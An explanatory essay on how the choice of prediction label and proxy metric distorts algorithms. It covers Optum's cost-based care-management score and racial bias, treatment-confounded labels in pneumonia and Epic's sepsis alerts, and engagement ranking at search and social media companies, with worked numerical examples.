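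Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily a patient gets care. If two people have the same recorded illnesses, the one who spent more last year may well spend more next year without being any sicker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input improves predictions of the real outcome (here, medical need) if the input enters the prediction linearly and, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, rises with the label (here, spending) but not with the real outcome. When the label differs from the outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more information still holds.

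### What doctors did with the scores

Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, made the model. In *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Morse quotes the company thanking the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost". The company called their conclusions misleading because hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

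Doctors had a say in who was enrolled, and the study allows a rough estimate of how much difference they made. The hospital enrolled patients in 1.3% of the records, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a simulation that chose patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the hospital's enrollment rate for that percentile. In the simulation, 18.3% of those chosen were Black. By their statistical test, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

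The doctors could have made most of the correction without any change in who reached them for review. When the simulation chose the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile of the score, 26.9% of those enrolled were Black. When it ignored the score and enrolled the people with the most predicted conditions overall, the share was only slightly higher, at 29.2%.

The study does not establish why so little of it happened. Some reasons were administrative, since enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Doctors may also have found it hard to judge their own patients against thousands they had never met. They are also likely to know least about patients who rarely get to appointments.

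### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a defensible label because sicker people do cost more on average, and insurance claims record costs in detail for everyone. The programme was also partly meant to save money, so a hospital could argue that it wanted to identify patients with high spending. Optum was not unusual in using cost, since the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used models, including this one, by how well they predicted it.

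Obermeyer and colleagues reply that total cost is a poor label even for saving money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing sudden deterioration that leads to emergency visits and hospital stays, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who needs a fixed course of an expensive drug has a high predicted cost that care management cannot reduce.

Avoidable cost is closer to what such a hospital wants. In the label experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of all avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. Even a manager who cared only about money would therefore have had a good reason to change the label. The avoidable-cost model's group also included about 50% more Black patients.

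### Need and benefit

Even with a perfect measure of illness, the hospital would not know which patients the programme would help most, because that depends on what would happen to each patient with and without it, and nobody observes both. Health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, as Autor (2025) notes in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. If that is true, they only need to predict which patients have the greatest needs.

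The patients with the greatest medical need may not be the ones who would benefit most from a care programme. Suppose two patients are considered for one place. The first has six chronic conditions and already sees excellent specialists, and the programme would cut her expected time in hospital from 10 days a year to 9. The second has three conditions and keeps missing appointments, and the programme would cut his from 6 days to 2. Ranking by need would give her the place and save one day a year, although giving it to him would save four.

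The 2019 study shows that healthier White patients got places in the programme ahead of sicker Black patients, but it does not measure how much patients benefited from a place. Any estimate of the health lost therefore depends on the hospital's own assumption that sicker patients benefit more. That assumption seems reasonable for many of these patients, because badly controlled blood sugar and blood pressure might improve with regular contact with a nurse. Obermeyer and colleagues also had to rule out that the programme had greatly changed that year's health measures, since successful treatment would have altered the outcomes they were using to judge the score.

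A hospital could test the assumption directly. If it has 100 places and 200 similarly eligible patients, it can assign the places by lottery and compare the outcomes of patients who got one with those who did not. With enough patients, it could see whether people with more conditions gain more.

### The manufacturer and the regulators

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the existing inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

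This is good evidence that changing the label can fix most of the problem without any special statistical method for fairness. The exact figure of 84% calls for some caution, because the new label included health and the test counted chronic conditions. A model should do well on a test that resembles its training label, and blood tests would have been a more independent check. The figure also comes from an experiment. The researchers hoped to include an improved version in a future round of development, but the paper does not report that the company had put one into use.

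Obermeyer later told Healthcare Innovation, in *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, that he and his colleagues had found similar results with other partners, some outside health care.

On 25 October 2019, the day *Science* published the study, New York's superintendent of financial services and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They called on the company to show that the model, which it sold as Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory, or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the letter as calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", which implies that leaving race out of the inputs was no defence.

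The financial regulator later told insurers to check outside data and AI systems for unfair discrimination, and to look for a less biased alternative if they found a disproportionate effect on one group. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* says these rules cover underwriting and pricing, which are different decisions from choosing patients for extra care. The result of any such check also depends on the outcome it uses. Impact Pro would have passed a test that compared predicted with actual cost by race. An article from Brookings recommends that regulators instead ask whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. They could do this from the scores alone, without seeing the company's code.

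### Labels in 2025 and 2026

Predicted cost is still widely used. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, pays private insurers according to a formula that predicts each member's cost from age, sex and diagnoses (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Cost is a more natural label here, because the payment is supposed to cover what the insurer will spend. But if a group has received too little care, a formula fitted to past spending may provide too little money for its future care. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* proposes fitting the formula to fairer spending targets instead.

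Some developers now test their own models for racial bias. Milliman, whose risk scores are used in care management, has described doing this with Medicare data. Researchers have also looked for ways to compare labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* introduces AEq, a measure that compares how readily a model learns from different groups' data. Among high-risk patients, AEq showed a clear gap of 0.47 between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was active chronic conditions.

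Counting conditions also has problems. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more recorded diagnoses, and the insurers keep the money regardless of what care those members receive. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, explain that this rewards insurers for recording as many conditions as possible, in their most severe form. The practice may cost the government tens of billions of dollars a year. In traditional Medicare, where the government generally pays for each service, records tend to leave conditions out. If a hospital trained a model on diagnosis counts from both kinds of coverage, two equally ill people could get different labels because they had different insurance.

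Diagnoses also depend on a patient seeing a doctor. In the 2019 data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.3 against 4.9) despite being sicker. Some of their illnesses may never have been recorded, so the recorded gap in conditions (4.8 against 3.8) may understate the true gap. Blood test results depend less on payment incentives and a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for people who have been tested.

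## Records of treatment as a measure of illness

Treatment changes who dies, so a model that predicts deaths well can still misidentify which patients are in most danger. Deaths have this flaw as a label even though they seem safer than diagnoses or blood tests, because hospitals record them accurately and everyone wants to prevent them.

### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, a neural network trained on records from Pittsburgh-area hospitals learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia (Tal, 2023, *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*). The association was real because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma so aggressively that their risk fell below the general population's. Someone noticed the problem in time, but a hospital that used these predictions to allocate beds would have given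 patients with asthma a dangerously low priority.

For example, suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 200 of whom have asthma. Under ordinary care, 20% of the patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of the others. Intensive care cuts each risk by three quarters. The doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they give intensive care to everyone who has it and ordinary care to everyone else.

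| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Deaths if everyone had ordinary care | 40 (20%) | 80 (10%) |
| Care they actually received | Intensive | Ordinary |
| Recorded deaths | 10 (5%) | 80 (10%) |

A model trained on the recorded deaths learns, correctly, that patients with asthma die half as often as other patients. If the hospital then uses the model to decide who can do without intensive care, it will move the patients with asthma to ordinary wards, and 40 of them will die instead of 10.

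The reversal doesn't require doctors to treat every patient with asthma intensively. If they choose a share s of them at random, the recorded death rate is

s × 5% + (1 − s) × 20%

This equals the other patients' 10% when s is two thirds. Above that share, asthma looks protective.

Collecting more records would not help this hospital, because none of its patients with asthma received ordinary care, so the 20% appears nowhere in the data. Even if a few had received ordinary care, they would probably have been the ones who looked least ill, and their death rate would understate the danger to the rest. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that missing outcomes of this kind can also affect models used in criminal justice and child welfare.

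### Who dies, and who would die without treatment

The 5% in the table is the share of patients who die under current care, and the 20% is the share who would die without it. A hospital forecasting next winter's deaths should use the 5%, as long as it plans to keep treating patients the same way. A doctor deciding whether a patient needs intensive care should start from the 20%, but she also needs the 5%, because the difference between the two is the effect of intensive care.

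Tal calls this kind of mismatch *target specification bias*. The model's designers measure a different variable from the one decision-makers have in mind. Physicians typically want to compare patients as if all of them would receive the same treatment, but the records come from patients who were treated differently. Similarly, a doctor choosing whom to refer for a test wants to know who would turn out to be ill if everyone had prompt and accurate testing, but recorded diagnoses also reflect the cost and availability of testing and other doctors' judgement.

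Tal disputes the common view that the pneumonia case is an argument for models that humans can read, and the table supports him. A readable model might help someone notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but it would make the same prediction as an unreadable one. Tal adds that better data tend to increase this bias. If the hospital had recorded asthma carelessly, some patients with asthma would be in the wrong column and the gap between 5% and 10% would look smaller, so correcting the records would make asthma look more protective.

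The usual accuracy measures would count the 5% as correct. Tal recommends borrowing from metrology, the science of measurement, which evaluates a clock or thermometer using a model of how it would behave without outside influences. For pneumonia, this means using medical knowledge to estimate what would have happened under ordinary care. This is harder than testing a clock in a cold room, because a hospital can't withhold care from patients with asthma to measure how many would die without it.

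### A sepsis alert that learned from doctors

In the pneumonia case, treatment changed the outcome, but treatment can also enter a model through its inputs, as it did in a widely used sepsis alert. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment improves survival, but the early symptoms are vague.

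Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of American patients, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. In Siwicki's interview, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the director says the model uses about 50 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs and medication orders.

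Medication orders are useful inputs to a model because they reveal what a doctor thinks. Suppose a patient develops a fever and her doctor, worried about sepsis, orders antibiotics and a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) at 10:15. Past patients with such orders often had sepsis, so the model gives her a much higher risk score at 10:20. At 11:05 her test results show failing kidneys, and she meets the formal definition of sepsis. Anyone who checks the records later will find that the model raised the alarm 45 minutes before the sepsis began, but the doctor had ordered treatment five minutes before the alarm.

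The label also depended on doctors, because Epic counted patients whose hospital had billed for sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The researcher Karandeep Singh objects in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that clinicians miss some cases, and such a model learns to predict the ones they recognise, at the time they recognise them.

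Billing codes can change even when the number of sick patients does not. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026) reports that after the system was introduced, the share of hospital stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% to 4.48%, while the share automatically counted as likely cases stayed at about 9.2%.

A model can score well by copying doctors' decisions. The standard measure of accuracy for these alerts is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. Suppose doctors order a blood culture for 90% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, and a model gives a score of 1 to everyone with an order and 0 to everyone else. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs.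 Another 18% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Before the doctors place their orders, every patient has a score of 0, so the AUROC is 0.5.

### Accuracy before doctors act

Singh, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published the first independent validation of Epic's model in 2021. It covered about 38,500 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis. They used a definition of sepsis close to the official ones and counted only the scores a patient received before meeting it. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

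Many of the patients the model caught were already getting treatment. It caught about 840 patients, a third of the 2,552 with sepsis, but only 183 of these had not received timely antibiotics. Since the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of the 183.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of doctors' orders directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy with three different cut-off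 times.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the definition and before any order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, an alert that came before any order was about as informative as picking a patient at random. Of the four types of order, blood cultures made the most difference. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before a culture order. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes another study with the same conclusion, that the model tended to predict sepsis long after clinicians had acted.

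Some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from timing, because predictions made earlier in a stay are based on less information and would be worse even if the model ignored doctors' orders. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Timing could therefore account for more than half of the fall in the AUROC of Epic's model, and the rest is probably due to that model's reliance on orders.

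The figure of 0.47 may also slightly understate the model's performance. The study used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours, which gave them many chances to reach a high one. For patients with sepsis, the study stopped counting scores at the first order, often within hours of arrival. This difference would affect both models, so it does not explain why the performance of Epic's model fell further.

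### Epic's reply and a trial at MetroHealth

Epic disputed the 2021 validation. In Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company says the researchers chose a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. The threshold affects how many alerts are false, but it cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on any one threshold. Epic made a better argument when it said doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Finding them could justify many false alarms if early treatment saved some of their lives.

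Better evidence for the alert came from MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, which randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care with the alert switched on. The alert also notified a pharmacist. Among the 598 patients with sepsis, the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital was 24.1 out of 28 with the alert and 22.5 without it, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). MetroHealth ended the trial early because the results were good, according to Siwicki's interview, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate benefits.

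This result is compatible with the low accuracy that Kamran and colleagues found. An alert that fires after a doctor suspects sepsis gives her no new information, but it can still bring in a pharmacist who gets the antibiotics to the patient sooner. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. The benefit also may not occur elsewhere, since Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

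Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. Epic's nursing director told Siwicki that customers had reported 20.6% lower sepsis mortality. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, associated sepsis alerts in general with a 19% lower risk of death. Some of these reductions may be real, but if an alert prompts staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the share of sepsis patients who die will fall even if nobody's treatment improves.

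### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first model. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own records. Its inputs still include the medicines staff have given, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

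The new version appears to rely much less on doctors' suspicions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among the sepsis cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors acted. It outperformed the first version at all four systems, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

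False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston, where staff could not see the scores. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second measure is closer to what a nurse who receives an alert wants to know, and it showed about 24 false alerts for each true one.

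Neither study measured whether the new version helps patients. Wong and colleagues also tested it while its alerts were live, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made a case count as sepsis. They found no rise in recorded sepsis at the four systems, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

The new label can mark sepsis hours after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are too few for a reliable general figure, but they suggest that an alert two hours before the recorded onset may often come too late to change the decision.

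The label still depends on treatment. To identify suspected infection, Wong and colleagues required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspects or treats therefore counts as not having it. If the model flags her, this counts as a false alarm in the evaluation, even though the alert is meant to find patients like her. Physicians could look for such cases by reviewing charts by hand, which Wong and colleagues describe as the standard for judging automated labels, but this would be slow for 227,091 visits.

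## Clicks, searches and viewing time as measures of value to users

A website records what its users do every second, and its engineers can test a change within days. Companies often treat these data as a sign of how much people value the service. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, two such measures once rose when the service got worse. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Distinct searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

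The experiment was an *A/B test*, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a service and compares how they behave. Random assignment makes it likely that the bug caused both increases. Reading them as improvements would have been a mistake, because people who got poor results had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results.

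Both numbers were close to the long-term goals of Bing's executives, which included more revenue per search and a larger share of all searches. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if short experiments were a good guide to those goals, Microsoft would make its search results worse on purpose.

### Splitting the search count

The search count is the product of two quantities:

searches per user = searches per session × sessions per user

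A session begins with a search and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Worse results raise the first factor because each task takes more attempts. The second factor is a better sign of whether people find the search engine useful, since satisfied users come back more often. Here is how the two could move after a bug like Bing's, with invented numbers:

| | Before the bug | First month | Later month |
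|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per session | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9.6 | 8 |
| Searches per user | 20 | 22.1 | 18.4 |

In the first month, the total rises by 10% even though people are already coming back less often. It doesn't fall below 20 until users make fewer than 8.7 visits a month, a drop of 13%. An experiment that ended after a few weeks would probably miss this.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the key metric to raise in Bing's experiments. They would like searches per session to fall, but only if people complete their tasks, since someone who stops after one search may have found the answer or given up. They would also not use revenue per user as a goal without other constraints, because a shop that raises its prices can earn more this month but may lose customers later.

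Sessions per user is still a proxy metric, since an office worker may return to a search engine every day because it came with her computer. But bad results cannot easily raise the number of sessions the way they raise the number of searches.

### How a feed scores a post

Social media companies apply far more optimisation pressure to user behaviour, because their software makes a new choice for every user on every visit. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new posts on Twitter (now X) at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads only a few hundred. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see advertisements. The software can't use that goal directly to choose the next post, so it uses *engagement*, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

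The software first gathers a set of candidate posts. For each one, a model predicts the probability that this particular user will take each type of action. The software multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Twitter published its scoring weights in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had done this before. Social Media Today gives the weights as 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and 10 for opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes. A like had a weight of 0.5, so one reply was worth 27 likes.

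Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. She has a 4% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 3% chance of replying to that. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are

photo: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185

political post: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.425

The political post scores much higher, although she is less than half as likely to like it. Her reply would count the same whether she agreed with the post or was furious about it.

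Even if the predictions in this example were perfectly accurate, employees would still choose the weights, and no record of past behaviour can show that a reply is worth 27 likes to the person who writes it. Twitter also changed the weights without much notice. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* gave an early reading in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the later figure, and Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing the code.

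Narayanan approved of how the formula gave a high weight to the chance that a user would mark a post as unwanted, and of how it seemed to ignore whether people merely paused on a post while scrolling. People pause on posts they would never choose to share.

X released new ranking code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the documentation published with it, a model based on the chatbot Grok now predicts engagement, and the engineers have removed every hand-designed feature. The final score is still a weighted sum. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, including how many seconds a user will spend looking at a post. X therefore uses a more powerful model to predict the same kind of proxy metric, which now includes the passive attention that Narayanan was glad to see left out.

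### YouTube and Facebook change what they count

Companies know that engagement can mislead, and some have replaced one measure of it with another. Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Suppose YouTube shows two videos, one with a misleading title and one with an accurate title, to 100 people each. Twenty people click on the misleading one and leave after half a minute, while eight click on the accurate one and watch for five minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks but only 10 minutes of total viewing time, compared with 40 for the other.

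YouTube switched its emphasis to watch time that year. This removed much of the reward for tricking people into a click, but it created a reason to make videos longer. A viewer with a leaking tap would prefer a three-minute repair guide to a fifteen-minute one, but the longer guide adds more watch time if she sits through it.

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook still had to turn this goal into a score. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like earned one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment thirty.

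An angry argument produces many substantial comments. In the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it now spread further, and that the change was having unhealthy effects on news and politics. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because the publishers were using the new score to pursue their own aims. Facebook was surely right to deny that a change in ranking was the source of the world's divisions, but its denial did not address the narrower complaint that the score rewarded hostile comments as much as friendly ones.

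The feed did not stay centred on friends either. In November 2025, a US federal judge ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner, in an antitrust case and found that people spent only about 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Outsiders can test whether a feed shows people what they value by asking those people about the posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for their paper *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

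Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. For each of these tweets, presented in random order, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the political leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

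The comparison with a chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see anger in both feeds, and the difference between the feeds shows what the ranking added.

The table gives that difference in standard deviations of the chronological feed. A positive number means more of the outcome in the engagement-ranked feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
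|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

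Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings partly on whether users return. Readers reported more of every emotion, including happiness. For political tweets alone, the increase in the tweet author's anger reached 0.75.

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. The audit suggests that little of that extra time came from a better selection of tweets. Participants preferred the ranked tweets only slightly overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. A company that measured only time spent would have counted all of the extra time as success.

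Readers may misjudge an author's emotions, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets. GPT-4 had no access to the pictures or links, but its labels gave the same general results.

The study has several limitations. It captured each feed at single moments. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%). They also had to evaluate every tweet, while ordinary users scroll past most of them. The ranking also affected the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and authors may learn to write what it promotes. This would make the measured differences too small.

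### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build an alternative feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty they had collected. This feed was bound to do well on the question used to build it, so the other outcomes are a better test. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness.

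Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When asked what they want to see, people apparently choose to hear less from their opponents and to see fewer attacks on their own side. This feed did not make readers feel significantly better about the other side than the engagement-ranked feed did.

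With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers first broke ties at random. When they instead ranked hostile tweets below others with the same score, hostility towards the other side fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side. A real platform would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, which might include civil ones by political opponents that people would be glad to read.

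A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feed with people's values rather than their ratings of posts. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each person's values and those in the posts. It averaged 0.30 for everything the followed accounts had posted and −0.15 for the posts that X's ranking was more likely to promote.

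The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was close to zero, slightly negative for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that X then shows them more to argue with because it weights replies so heavily.

This explanation fits the numbers, but the evidence for it is thin. The labelled engagement data consisted of 961 actions, few of them replies, by 149 people, and the researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test. A person's values are also an imperfect guide to what she wants to read; someone who cares deeply about nature, for example, may want to know about an oil spill.

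### The dispute over clicks and answers

Economists usually trust *revealed preferences*, meaning what people choose, over *stated preferences*, meaning what they say they want, because people lose nothing by giving an inaccurate survey answer. A man may say he wants serious reporting because he would like to be that kind of reader, or because he thinks the researcher would approve, and then spend every evening watching football clips. If a company filled his feed with foreign affairs, he might reasonably complain that it had ignored ten years of evidence about what he enjoys.

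Companies also have more data for predicting behaviour than for predicting survey answers, because users act on many posts but rarely answer a question about one. And people sometimes blame software for what users chose deliberately. Milli and colleagues note that studies found viewers of extreme political channels on YouTube often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many critics had blamed YouTube's recommendations.

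The case for measuring value by behaviour fails if people regularly do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been a kindness, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

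Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of someone looking at a series of posts or videos. She has a reflective side, whose judgement the model treats as her real preference, and an impulsive side that reacts only to the item in front of her. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to her reflective side, while that side is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time one item takes.
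- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item pulls her on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality *moreishness*.

The session has two parts. The first lasts until her reflective side has had enough. Since the chance of that is 1 − q after each item, this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to her. In the second part she would like to leave but keeps going as long as each item pulls her on. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and costs her W each time. Adding the two parts gives

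items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, she foresees this and doesn't visit at all. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
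| Hardest she will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only session length cannot tell the second row from the third. Both changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one raises the value to the user from 5 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1.

If the company can change only p, it will see engagement rise with each increase. The session is longest when net value reaches zero, because any shorter session leaves room to increase p. If the company increases p any further, the user quits. This would baffle anyone reading the dashboard, because the most engaged users would suddenly close their accounts.

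Engagement is sometimes a good guide in this model. Suppose the more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4 × p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the net value rises from 5 to 6 and sessions lengthen from 10 items to 11. Beyond that point sessions keep getting longer but the net value falls, reaching zero at about 19 items. A team that found engagement and satisfaction rising together in its first few tests could easily keep increasing p past 0.5.

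The company in this model wants only to please its users, so the failure can happen without advertising, although advertising gives a real company less reason to stop. The model also shows a weakness in Bing's preferred measure, a count of visits. The user keeps visiting as long as the net value is above zero, so the count would not reveal a fall in value from 5 to almost 0. Real people probably cut back more gradually, which would give some warning.

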